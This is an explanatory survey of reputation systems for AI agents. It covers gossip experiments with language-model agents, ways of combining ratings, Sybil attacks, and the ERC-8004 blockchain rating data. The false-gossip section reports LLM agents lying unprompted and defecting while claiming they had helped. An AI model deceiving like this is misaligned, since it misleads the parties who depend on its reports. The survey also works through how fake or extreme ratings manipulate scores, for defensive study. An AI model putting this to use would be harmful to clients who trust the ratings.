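*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether gossip alone can sustain cooperation when agents cannot choose their partners. In its system, ALIGN, one agent acts and its partner witnesses the action, then sends everyone a message of up to 150 words in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. All messages stay in a public log, but no central authority checks them or turns them into scores.

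The main test was a donation game with nine agents, in which a donor who helped lost 1 point and the recipient gained 5. The same pair never met twice, and agents alternated between the two roles. Every agent was prompted to care only about its own long-term payoff.

Zhu and colleagues first worked out when a selfish agent should help. They used a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes a payoff one round later worth $\gamma$ times as much as a payoff now. Suppose agents help only those that nobody has reported for defecting. A donor that keeps helping pays $c$, receives $b$ in the next round, pays $c$ again, and so on. Its total payoff is

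$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \cdots = \frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

A donor that defects gets 0 from then on, because nobody helps it again. Helping is therefore worthwhile if $\gamma \geq c/b$, which is 0.2 in this game. This assumes that witnesses tell the truth, although in the proof their payoff is the same if they lie.

Without gossip, cooperation is not an equilibrium, because future partners cannot learn what a donor did. Cooperation also fails if everyone knows when the game will end. Nobody has a selfish reason to help in the last round, so helping in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

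The experiment compared these conditions using eight models. Every run lasted 36 rounds, but in the open-ended games the models were told in the prompt that play would continue indefinitely. The table gives the percentage of donors that helped, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 |
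| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |

Gossip greatly increased cooperation in the open-ended game for all eight models. The effect was less consistent in a prisoner's dilemma version, where cooperation with gossip ranged from 17% for Llama to 100% for DeepSeek in reasoning mode.

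Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market in which six sellers chose the quality of their products and six buyers posted public reviews. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o Mini, the reviews did not improve total welfare.

### Reasoning and over-cooperation

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate even when it does not. The reasoning models did almost always defect in the game with a known end, but only two of the four chat models over-cooperated. The best comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they tested in both reasoning and chat modes. In both modes, it defected when the end was known and cooperated at high rates when the game was open-ended and included gossip.

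The reasoning models differed more clearly from the others when the discount factor was 0.1, which made future help worth too little to justify helping. GPT-4o Mini still helped every time, and DeepSeek in chat mode helped 27% of the time. DeepSeek in reasoning mode never helped, and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. Kimi was an exception among the reasoning models and helped 52% of the time.

The models therefore differ in how closely they follow incentives, but their category does not reliably predict this. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

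### Does RepuNet need altruists?

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet depends on altruistic agents that its designers placed in the population. In the longer 2025 version of the RepuNet paper, the prompts for every scenario did describe ten agents as altruistic or community-minded and ten as self-interested.

The altruists alone cannot explain the results. The same ten were present without RepuNet, when cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 9%, so they must have mostly defected too. With RepuNet, cooperation reached 93%. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, even if the altruists always did.

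The altruists may still have been needed to start rewarding good reputations. Running RepuNet with only self-interested agents would test this. ALIGN shows that a population can cooperate without altruistic prompts. In the open-ended donation game, DeepSeek in reasoning mode never helped without gossip and always helped with it.

However, agents may still be altruistic without altruistic prompts. GPT-4o Mini, the model used in RepuNet's main experiments, cooperated 91% of the time in ALIGN's open-ended prisoner's dilemma even without gossip. Its training may have made it cooperative whatever the prompt said. But RepuNet also produced 95% cooperation with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it does not depend on that one model.

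### Learning to assign reputations

RepuNet and ALIGN use models that have already learned about praise and blame from their training data. Agents can also learn to judge one another from scratch through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour by trial and error to increase their own rewards. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Ren, Li and colleagues (2025; a different team from RepuNet's), introduces a method called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2).

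They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played social dilemmas with its four neighbours. Every agent had two small neural networks. One chose whether to cooperate, and the other rated the neighbours. An agent's reputation $P$, between 0 and 1, was a running average of the ratings it received. During training, this reputation changed the agent's reward from the game, $r$, to

$$r' = \beta r + (1-\beta)Pr$$

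where $\beta$ sets how much of the reward is independent of reputation. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, mutual cooperation pays 1 point per neighbour, and defecting against a cooperator pays 1.3. Among four cooperators, a cooperator earns 4 points and a defector 5.2. If their reputations are 0.8 and 0.1, their adjusted rewards are 3.6 and 2.86, so cooperation becomes more profitable.

The rating network learned to give ratings that led neighbours to treat the rater better. Training also penalised it for disagreeing with other raters. A small penalty worked best. When the temptation to defect was strongest, a large penalty produced the least cooperation.

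Agents that learned without reputations ended up not cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. When agents could see reputations but their rewards did not depend on them, cooperation reached 95% if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 1.1, but stayed at 0% if it was 1.3. With LR2, cooperation at those payoffs was 100% and 98%, respectively. The agents learned to give defectors ratings close to 0 but were slower to reward cooperators. Clusters of cooperators formed and expanded, much as they did in RepuNet.

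LR2 makes reputation valuable by building it into the reward. A developer can do this when training its own agents, but a marketplace cannot change the goals of other companies' agents. It can only affect their behaviour through consequences such as lost partners.

### Text or numbers

Unlike a single number, text can include the reason for an agent's action, for example that it refused to help another agent because that agent was a known defector. But numbers are easier for programs to compare and combine.

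Zhu and colleagues tested the value of text by replacing ALIGN's messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, while in the other, agents had to work out the meaning themselves. Averaged over the eight models, donors helped 86% of the time with text, 77% with explained digits, and 43% with unexplained digits. For o4-mini, explaining the digits raised cooperation from 20% to 99%, slightly higher than with text.

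Shared meaning therefore mattered more than the choice between text and digits. The evidence is weak for Zhu and colleagues' claim that digits cannot fully replace text. Four models did worse with explained digits than with text, but each difference was only about as large as its statistical uncertainty. A single digit is also much cruder than a graded score. RepuNet stores both a description and a score, but Ren and colleagues did not test them separately.

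Text also takes more compute to use, because ALIGN gives an agent the entire public log each time it acts. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only messages about the current partner, which would make larger populations practical.

### False gossip

Some of ALIGN's agents sent false messages even though nobody had told them to lie. One Qwen3 agent received help but reported that the donor had defected and advised others not to cooperate with that donor. A Gemini agent praised a defector for cooperating. Average cooperation remained fairly high in the main donation game despite such errors.

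Zhu and colleagues also introduced attackers. In one test, an attacker always defected and sent no messages, and the other agents helped it less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. In another, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking gossip against their own experience.

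When donors could report on their own actions, cooperation under ALIGN fell from 94% to 15% for Llama, from 73% to 22% for Kimi, and from 69% to 0% for Qwen3. These agents often defected and then claimed to have helped, although the recipient could contradict them. DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini remained cooperative and almost always told the truth.

Another defence, described earlier, is to rate agents separately as partners and as sources. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) tested this in simulations of 200 agents that followed fixed rules. When agents always reported that others had defected and listeners believed them, cooperation collapsed. Listeners who recognised the malicious gossip did best by ignoring it and continuing to cooperate with the gossiper. Treating malicious gossipers as bad partners also destroyed cooperation, because agents then punished one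 another for what they said.

This defence works only if listeners can recognise malicious gossip, and the simulation set how often they did. RepuNet separates the two roles less clearly, since its listeners judge credibility by the gossiper's general reputation. An agent that cooperates reliably but lies about its rivals might therefore be believed.

### Exclusion and closed groups

Even honest witnesses make mistakes, and under the strict strategy used in ALIGN's proof, a single report of defection means that an agent never receives help again. If 5% of reports wrongly accuse a helpful donor, the chance of avoiding a false accusation after $n$ donations is $0.95^n$, or 81% after four donations and 49% after fourteen. Each agent in ALIGN's main experiment was a donor only four times, so the runs were too short to show how such errors build up. The language-model agents also did not have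 to follow the strict strategy.

Average results can hide harm to one agent. In a 36-round donation game with nine agents, each agent has four turns to receive help. If the others always refuse one innocent agent but help everyone else, the cooperation rate is still 89%.

An early false rumour could be especially harmful when agents choose their partners. An agent with a bad reputation needs new encounters to show that it cooperates, but others may avoid it. In ALIGN, it has some chance to recover because pairing is random and it can still earn praise as a donor. In RepuNet, favourable gossip cannot create a link between agents that have never met, so a closed group could be harder to enter. Neither experiment measured how often innocent agents suffered lasting exclusion. The lay summary of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* calls for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion, but Zhu and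 colleagues did not test any designed to help a wrongly accused agent recover.

A running average like LR2's would let old accusations fade. If each new round of ratings makes up 10% of the updated reputation score, an agent whose score has fallen to 0 needs seven rounds of perfect ratings to get back above 0.5. It can recover only if others keep dealing with it, so a system with partner choice may need to reserve some encounters for newcomers and agents with poor reputations.

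## How ratings are combined into a score

As of October 2026, AI agents on the site agent.reviews rate software tools on three five-point scales, for other agents to read. A reader that wants one number per tool has to decide how to combine the scales. Suppose one tool averages 5, 5 and 2, and another averages 4, 4 and 4. With equal weights, both score 4. If the third scale counts double, the first tool drops to 3.5 and ranks below the second, which stays at 4.

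Any platform that publishes a score has to choose how to combine ratings. That choice determines how far a single rater can move the score, whose ratings count most, and how quickly an agent can recover from bad ratings.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number. The median is the middle rating once they are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. Suppose ten clients give an agent 70, 74, 76, 78, 80, 80, 82, 84, 86 and 90. The mean, the median and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest ratings are all 80.

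Now an eleventh client enters 190, on a platform that accepts any number. The mean rises to 90 and the trimmed mean to 81.1, while the median stays at 80. If the client enters 10,000 instead, the mean rises to 982, but the trimmed mean and median are the same as with 190.

Statisticians describe a method's resistance to bad inputs by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move the result without limit. For the mean it is effectively zero, because one bad input is enough no matter how many honest ones there are. It is about 50% for the median and about 10% for a trimmed mean that cuts 10% from each end.

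ERC-8004, a protocol launched in January 2026 for listing and rating agents on public blockchains, uses a plain mean as its built-in summary and accepts values as large as $10^{38}$ in either direction. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that a single rating of $(n+1)t - nm$ moves a mean of $m$ over $n$ ratings to any target $t$. The most-rated agent they found had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, which one rating of about −155,000 would bring to 0. They recommend using a median or trimmed mean and limiting the values raters can enter.

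The median, however, can hide bad outcomes for a minority of clients. If 60% of clients give a tool five stars and 40% give it one star because it deleted their files, the median is 5, while the mean of 3.4 signals a problem. Many decent tools would also tie at a median of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so the score would do little to separate them.

### Moving a score when ratings have a ceiling

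A ceiling on ratings rules out the single enormous value, but an attacker can still submit many top ratings. Let the ceiling be $v$, and suppose $n$ ratings have a mean of $m$. After $k$ more ratings of $v$, the mean is $(nm + kv)/(n+k)$. For this to reach a target $t$ between $m$ and $v$, the attacker needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n\,(t-m)}{v-t} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 10$, $m = 80$, $t = 90$ and $v = 100$, the answer is $10 \times 10 / 10 = 10$. The table shows what happens on the way there, using the ten client ratings above.

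| Ratings of 100 added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 80 |
| 5 | 86.7 | 84 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 88 |
| 9 | 89.5 | 90 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 95 |
| 11 | 90.5 | 100 |

The first few fake ratings move the median less than the mean, but here the median reaches 90 one rating sooner. Once the fakes outnumber the honest ratings, the median jumps to 100, which the mean never reaches. The median therefore works well against a few dishonest raters but poorly against someone who can supply most of the ratings.

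Lowering a good score takes fewer ratings than raising it by the same amount. If the lowest possible rating is 0, pulling the mean down to $t$ takes $n(m-t)/t$ ratings, again rounded up. Two ratings of 0 lower the example agent's score from 80 to below 70, while raising it from 80 to 90 takes ten ratings of 100.

Both formulas grow with $n$, so the scores of agents with few ratings are the easiest to change. An agent with two ratings averaging 80 needs only two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. A platform can guard against this by starting every agent with some imaginary ratings, say ten of 70. The same agent then has a score of 71.7 and needs 22 ratings of 100 to reach 90. An honest newcomer whose work is perfect also needs 20 such ratings.

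A platform also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each rating or to each rater. If nine clients each give an agent one rating of 60 and a tenth gives it 91 ratings of 100, the mean over ratings is 96.4 and the mean over raters is 64. On one of the blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

### Ratings on different scales

The arithmetic so far makes sense only if all the numbers measure the same thing in the same units. ERC-8004 deliberately doesn't require this. A rater attaches free-form tags to a number to indicate what it measures, so the number may be a score out of 100, a yes or no, a response time or a sum of money. On the blockchain Base, Xiong and colleagues found 732 values with the tag "revenues", averaging about 1,640. An agent with one value of about that size and a few ordinary ratings would have a mean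 in the hundreds, which wouldn't measure its quality.

Selecting a single tag does not always make ratings comparable. On Ethereum, the 19 values tagged "review" had a mean of 36.5 and a median of 4, apparently because some raters used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. A 4 could therefore mean very good or terrible. Taking the median does not solve this, because it reduces the effect of a few bad values but does not put the ratings on a common scale.

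Rescaling works only if the platform knows which scale each rater used, and even then the result depends on the method. For example, the agent registry Agentries takes ratings from 1.00 to 10.00. Dividing each rating by its scale's maximum gives 0.8 for both an 8 on Agentries and 4 stars out of 5. Measuring how far each rating lies between its scale's minimum and maximum gives 0.78 for the 8 and 0.75 for the 4 stars. Rescaling also doesn't correct for raters' different habits, since some give 5 stars whenever nothing goes wrong and others only for exceptional work.

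Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that assigns each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, which specifies whether higher values are better, as with success rate, or worse, as with response time. The contract would enforce the range, and one standard tag would hold the overall rating. This would make ERC-8004 less flexible than its designers wanted, but consumers would know which numbers they can average.

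### Weighting raters by their own standing

A plain mean counts every rater's opinion equally. *Gossip-based aggregation of trust in decentralized reputation systems* (Bachrach, Parnes and colleagues, 2008) showed that a population can compute this mean without a central record. Each agent starts with a weight of 1 and a sum equal to its opinion of the target, which is a number between 0 and 1. In every round, it keeps half of its sum and half of its weight, and sends the other halves to a randomly chosen agent. Each agent then adds what it received to what it kept. At every agent, the sum divided by the weight approaches the population's average opinion, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

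An agent deciding whether to deal with the target compares this estimate with its own threshold and continues the rounds until the estimate is clearly above or below that threshold. A target far above the threshold gets a decision sooner and can complete more deals, so it has a reason to keep its reputation well above the minimum.

One agent that misreports its opinion can move this average by at most $1/n$, but an operator with half of the accounts supplies half of the ratings. One response is to give more weight to raters that are themselves well rated. The weights and scores then depend on each other, so the system recalculates both until they stop changing.

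The best-known method is EigenTrust, from 2003. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks in which some members distributed fake files. Each member counts its satisfactory downloads from every other member and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It replaces negative totals with zero, then divides by the sum, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. If $c_{ij}$ is the share that $i$ gives to $j$, the global trust values $t$ follow from repeating

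$$t_j^{\text{new}} = \sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i$$

until they stop changing. Take three agents. A gives 75% of its trust to B and 25% to C, B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C gives everything to A. Everyone starts with one third.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
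| 4 | 0.422 | 0.328 | 0.250 |
| Final values | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

In round 1, for example, A receives half of B's third and all of C's, for a total of 0.5. A simple average of the shares each agent receives would rank B and C equally. EigenTrust ranks B higher because its support comes from A, the most trusted of the three.

The weakness appears when a group receives trust but never passes any out. Suppose two new agents, X and Y, give all their trust to each other. As long as nobody else trusts them, they can only circulate the trust they started with. But if A has a good experience with X and now gives 70% of its trust to B, 20% to C and 10% to X, the pair gains trust in every round and never returns any. A, B and C together lose about 4% of their remaining trust each round, so half of it is gone after roughly sixteen rounds, and eventually X and Y hold all of it.

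Kamvar and colleagues limited this by returning part of the trust in each round to a few members chosen in advance, such as the network's founders. If 20% goes back to A every round, the final values are 0.43 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.16 for C, 0.09 for X and 0.08 for Y. X and Y still hold 17% of all trust between them, although only one other agent trusts either of them, and it gives them a tenth of its trust. Y has 8% even though no agent except X has dealt with it. Trust that enters the pair stays for five rounds on average, so the pair ends up with five times what flows in per round.

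This repair makes the system depend on whoever chooses the trusted members. EigenTrust also treats a known cheat and a stranger alike, since both get zero from the rater. Because the values always add up to 1, they are only relative, and one agent's value can rise only if others' values fall.

### Scores from pairwise contests

Many raters find it easier to pick the better of two results than to put a number on either. Comparisons also avoid the problem of mismatched scales. The usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent a strength $s$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

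$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

If A has strength 9, B has 3 and C has 1, then A should beat B in 75% of contests, B should beat C in 75%, and A should beat C in 90%. The odds multiply along the chain, so A's 3 to 1 odds against B and B's 3 to 1 odds against C give A 9 to 1 odds against C. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual results most probable. With those strengths, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

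The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, uses the same model on a logarithmic scale and updates the ratings after each contest. If $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the expected result for $i$ is $1/(1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400})$. The system subtracts the expected result from the actual result, multiplies the difference by a fixed step, usually 16 or 32, and adds the product to $i$'s rating.

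Suppose an agent with an Elo rating of 1,600 meets one rated 1,400. The stronger agent should win 76% of the time. If it does, it gains $32 \times 0.24 = 7.7$ points and the weaker agent loses the same amount. If the weaker agent wins, 24.3 points pass the other way, making the ratings 1,575.7 and 1,424.3. An upset changes the ratings more because it was less expected. Elo takes little computation, but its ratings depend on the order of the contests, unlike those from a Bradley–Terry fit over all results.

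### Cycles and copies

Both methods assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. The three options receive equal ratings, so Elo predicts an even contest in every pairing, although one side always wins. No other ranking does better, since whichever option is ranked first loses to one ranked below it.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found such a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time. The second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The researchers then added two more numbers per program to capture how it fared against particular opponents, and the extended model predicted the right favourite in all three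 pairings. However, with three numbers per program, the model no longer gives a single ranking.

Agents that sell services can form cycles too. A fast agent may beat a thorough one on clients' first impressions, the thorough one may beat a cheap one, and the cheap one may beat the fast one on price.

Cycles also make ratings sensitive to which agents take part. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 99% probability, and all pairs meet equally often. All three Elo ratings settle at 1,500. Then C's operator enters an exact copy of C.

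| | Before the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,410 |
| B | 1,500 | 1,590 |
| C | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Copy of C | – | 1,500 |

B gains 90 points because it now beats two opponents, and A loses 90 because it now loses to two, although neither agent has changed. The ratings now imply that B beats A 74% of the time, but B still loses to A 99% of the time. C's rating doesn't change, so the copy mainly helps someone who also runs B or competes with A. Because so many agents run on the same few models, a population can also contain unplanned near-copies.

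### Nash averaging and deviation ratings

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent would not change the scores. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose a mix of agents, trying to beat the other's mix. In equilibrium, both choose a mix that no other mix can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the most even one. An agent's score is its average result against that mix, with results measured as the logarithm of the odds of winning.

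In the cycle above, the mix is one third each of A, B and C, and everyone scores 0. When the copy of C is added, A and B keep their thirds, C and its copy get a sixth each, and everyone still scores 0. If one agent beats all the others, the mix consists of that agent alone, and the others are scored on how they do against it. An operator therefore gains nothing from adding weak opponents. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of agents trained to play football in simulation, used the method to choose a fixed set of test opponents from ten earlier teams.

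The same idea works for agents and tasks. One player chooses the agents, and the other chooses the tasks on which those agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the programs had seemed better than the human because the collection included too many games that suited the programs.

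The method's inventors call it "a harsh master", and small changes in the data can cause large jumps in the scores. In one of their examples, they add a real difference in skill to a three-agent cycle and gradually increase it. All three agents stay tied until the difference reaches a certain point. One of them then becomes the sole leader, and another's score drops at once from 0 to about −1.5, equivalent to winning 18% of its contests with the leader. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium scores may depend on just a few tasks even when results on many are available. It adds that if repeating a task doesn't change the scores, users have no way to make an important task count for more.

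Nash averaging is also limited to two-sided contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by using a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of players' choices such that no player expects to gain by switching to one fixed choice. A choice's rating is the average gain from switching to it. In equilibrium this gain is never positive, so the best possible rating is 0. Many distributions usually qualify, so the method selects one that makes the largest gain as low as possible, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats the process for the remaining choices.

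Marris and colleagues proved that the resulting ratings always exist, are unique, and stay the same when someone adds a copy of an existing choice or a random mix of several. A choice that is at least as good as another in all circumstances never gets a lower rating. In a test on rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, they could make any of the three choices come out highest on a plain average by changing the mix of opponents. The three deviation ratings stayed equal as long as rock still beat scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beat rock.

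Marris and colleagues ranked language models using results on 18 tasks from August 2024. Four models tied for first because each was strong on different tasks: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tie may be the most accurate description of these agents, but a marketplace still has to list one of them first, and a client with a particular job would learn more from their scores on similar jobs.

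### Old ratings and new ones

Ratings go out of date. An agent's developer can replace the underlying model and keep the agent's name, and a mean over the agent's whole history will be slow to reflect the change. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ratings with a mean of 95, and clients avoid agents below 90. The agent could cheat 55 clients in a row, get a 0 from each, and still have a mean above 90.

Recency weighting gives newer ratings more influence. In a running average like LR2's, where each new rating makes up 10% of the score, a single 0 lowers the agent's score from 95 to 85.5, and clients learn of the problem at once. Gartner, whose Peer Insights site collects reviews of business software, uses a milder version in one of its reports, where reviews from the first six months of an 18-month period count half as much as later ones. If reviews arrive at a steady rate, the oldest third makes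 up 20% of the result.

A score that reacts faster to new ratings is also noisier. If individual ratings typically differ from an agent's true average by 15 points, a plain mean of 1,000 ratings is off by about half a point. If each new rating instead makes up 10% of the updated score, the typical error is 3.4 points, the same as for a plain mean of 19 ratings, and more ratings don't reduce it. Honest agents near the threshold would keep crossing it by chance.

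Agents can also recover quickly after cheating deliberately. The agent that fell to 85.5 is back above 90 after four ratings of 100. If it kept cheating one client in twelve and earned 100 from the rest, it would still be above 90 about two thirds of the time. For the same reason, it takes fewer fake ratings to raise a score. With a plain mean, raising an agent from 80 to 90 takes 1,000 ratings of 100 if it already has 1,000 ratings. With the 10% rule, it takes seven, however many ratings the agent already has.

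## Fake raters and the defences against them

The formula that combines ratings determines how many fake ratings an attacker needs, but the protection this gives depends on the cost of each extra rater. If an attack takes 22 top ratings and accounts are free, the attacker can open 22 accounts. When one party secretly runs many accounts to multiply its influence, computer scientists call them Sybil identities, after John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

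Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible in practice unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Without one, a network can tell accounts apart only by what they send and what they can do. It could ask every account to solve a hard puzzle at the same time, since one computer can solve only a limited number before the deadline. But an operator with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass for a thousand members. If the accounts solve their puzzles at different times, one computer can pass for any number of them. RNWY, a site that publishes trust scores for AI agents, concludes that a defence can only make fake identities expensive and easier to detect.

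### Cheap names and honest newcomers

An operator can also use new accounts one after another. An agent that has cheated can return under a new name with a clean record, so a bad reputation never hurts it more than being unknown does. A population can then deter cheating only by treating unknown agents worse than established ones.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). The prisoner's dilemma used in *CoopEval* illustrates their argument. If everyone cooperates with newcomers, an agent can defect in every round under a new name and earn 3 points a round instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating.

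Suppose instead that newcomers must "pay their dues" by cooperating in their first round while their established partner defects. A newcomer then gets 0 points in that round instead of 2. An agent that cheats and changes its name gains 1 point from cheating but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating lowers its score on average as long as the chance of another round is above one half.

Honest newcomers face the same penalty. When one of them meets an established agent, the two together get 3 points instead of 4. If one encounter in ten is like this, the population loses 2.5% of its points. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains much more cooperation in a large population where names are free and agents sometimes make mistakes.

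They also considered two ways around the problem. An entry fee lets others trust newcomers at once, but it shuts out those who expect to earn little. The other is a free name that nobody can replace, which requires someone to check that no operator gets two. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's accounts on several blockchains, offers some of the same protection. A penalty stays with the agent's main identity even after the agent unlinks the account that incurred it, but this rule doesn't stop an operator from starting again with a new main identity.

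### Scores that fake accounts cannot raise

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no useful symmetric scoring formula can resist Sybil identities. They represented a population as a network in which each link shows how much one agent trusts another. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and treats no agent as special.

An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation formula by copying the whole network. Suppose five agents have rated one another and X has the highest score. The attacker opens five accounts and reproduces every link among them. Because a symmetric formula scores accounts only by their position in the network, it gives X and its copy the same score, and the attacker owns an account that ties for first place. EigenTrust has this weakness too, unless it returns some trust to members chosen in advance.

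An asymmetric formula avoids the problem by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the client who is asking. Maximum flow, for example, treats each link as a pipe of limited capacity and calculates how much trust can pass from the client to an agent. If the client's contacts trust an attacker up to 4 units in total, the attacker's score is at most 4. A hundred fake accounts that each trust the attacker up to 1,000 units add nothing, because no trust reaches them from the client.

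Maximum flow protects scores but not rankings. Suppose a client trusts V up to 10 and W up to 6, and V trusts W up to 5. W scores 11 and V scores 10. V can lower W's score to 6 and take first place by withdrawing its trust in W. A formula that counts only the best path prevents this, since W scores 6 and V scores 10 whether or not V trusts W, but it ignores the evidence from additional paths.

Under either formula, different clients see different scores for the same agent, and an agent with no path from the client gets no trust.

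### ERC-8004 and its three registries

The ERC-8004 standard is a large test of what happens when almost anyone can rate. It defines three registries on public blockchains, which are shared records that anyone can read and, for a small fee, add to.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The owner can transfer this identity, so a buyer can acquire an agent's feedback record along with its name. The reputation registry stores feedback from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators, but an owner can get around this rule by paying for a new account and rating from there. The third registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by May 2026.

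An early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a stricter rule, under which an agent would authorise a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. This would have kept strangers from attacking an agent's score. It would also have let agents choose their raters, and an agent could still have authorised fake clients of its own.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They looked for payment proofs and task records as evidence that a rater had dealt with the agent. They also flagged raters that seemed to share an operator, then counted the rated agents that would have no feedback without those raters.

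| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

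Evidence is optional, so a rating without it may still come from a real client. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether raters on Base had ever made a payment of the type used by x402, a protocol through which software pays for individual web requests. About 94% had not. Some may have used free services or paid in another way, but this finding doesn't depend on identifying who operates each rater.

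Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the network, had a valid file that listed at least one service, so most had little to rate.

### How reliable are the flags?

A new blockchain account usually needs money from another account before it can pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater back through these first payments and flagged raters whose funding came from the same source. They also linked raters on different networks when the same address had funded them.

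Shared funding is weak evidence of shared control. A cryptocurrency exchange may fund thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a platform may pay its users' first fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funding sources, but exchanges and platforms can also send money from ordinary accounts. Unless an analyst excludes those too, the method will flag honest raters. It can also miss an operator who funds each account from a different source.

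The ratings that came with payment proofs raise the same doubt. On Base, flagged raters wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence. The proof field accepts any text, but 669 of the 770 proofs on Base contained a payment code that matched a real transfer. All but one of those transfers went to the escrow account of a single marketplace. Operators may have been paying their own agents, but if the marketplace supplied its users' first funds, the flagged raters would also include ordinary customers.

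The raters' behaviour is stronger evidence, at least for the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded twenty raters that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the network's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded eighty accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive.

Such patterns point to automation, which is not always deceptive. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found that one address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings for the first 10,000 agents. Common tags in the dataset included "liveness" and "reachability", and a program that checks whether agents are online could produce many honest ratings of this kind. Liu's labels for high-volume raters do not imply bad intent.

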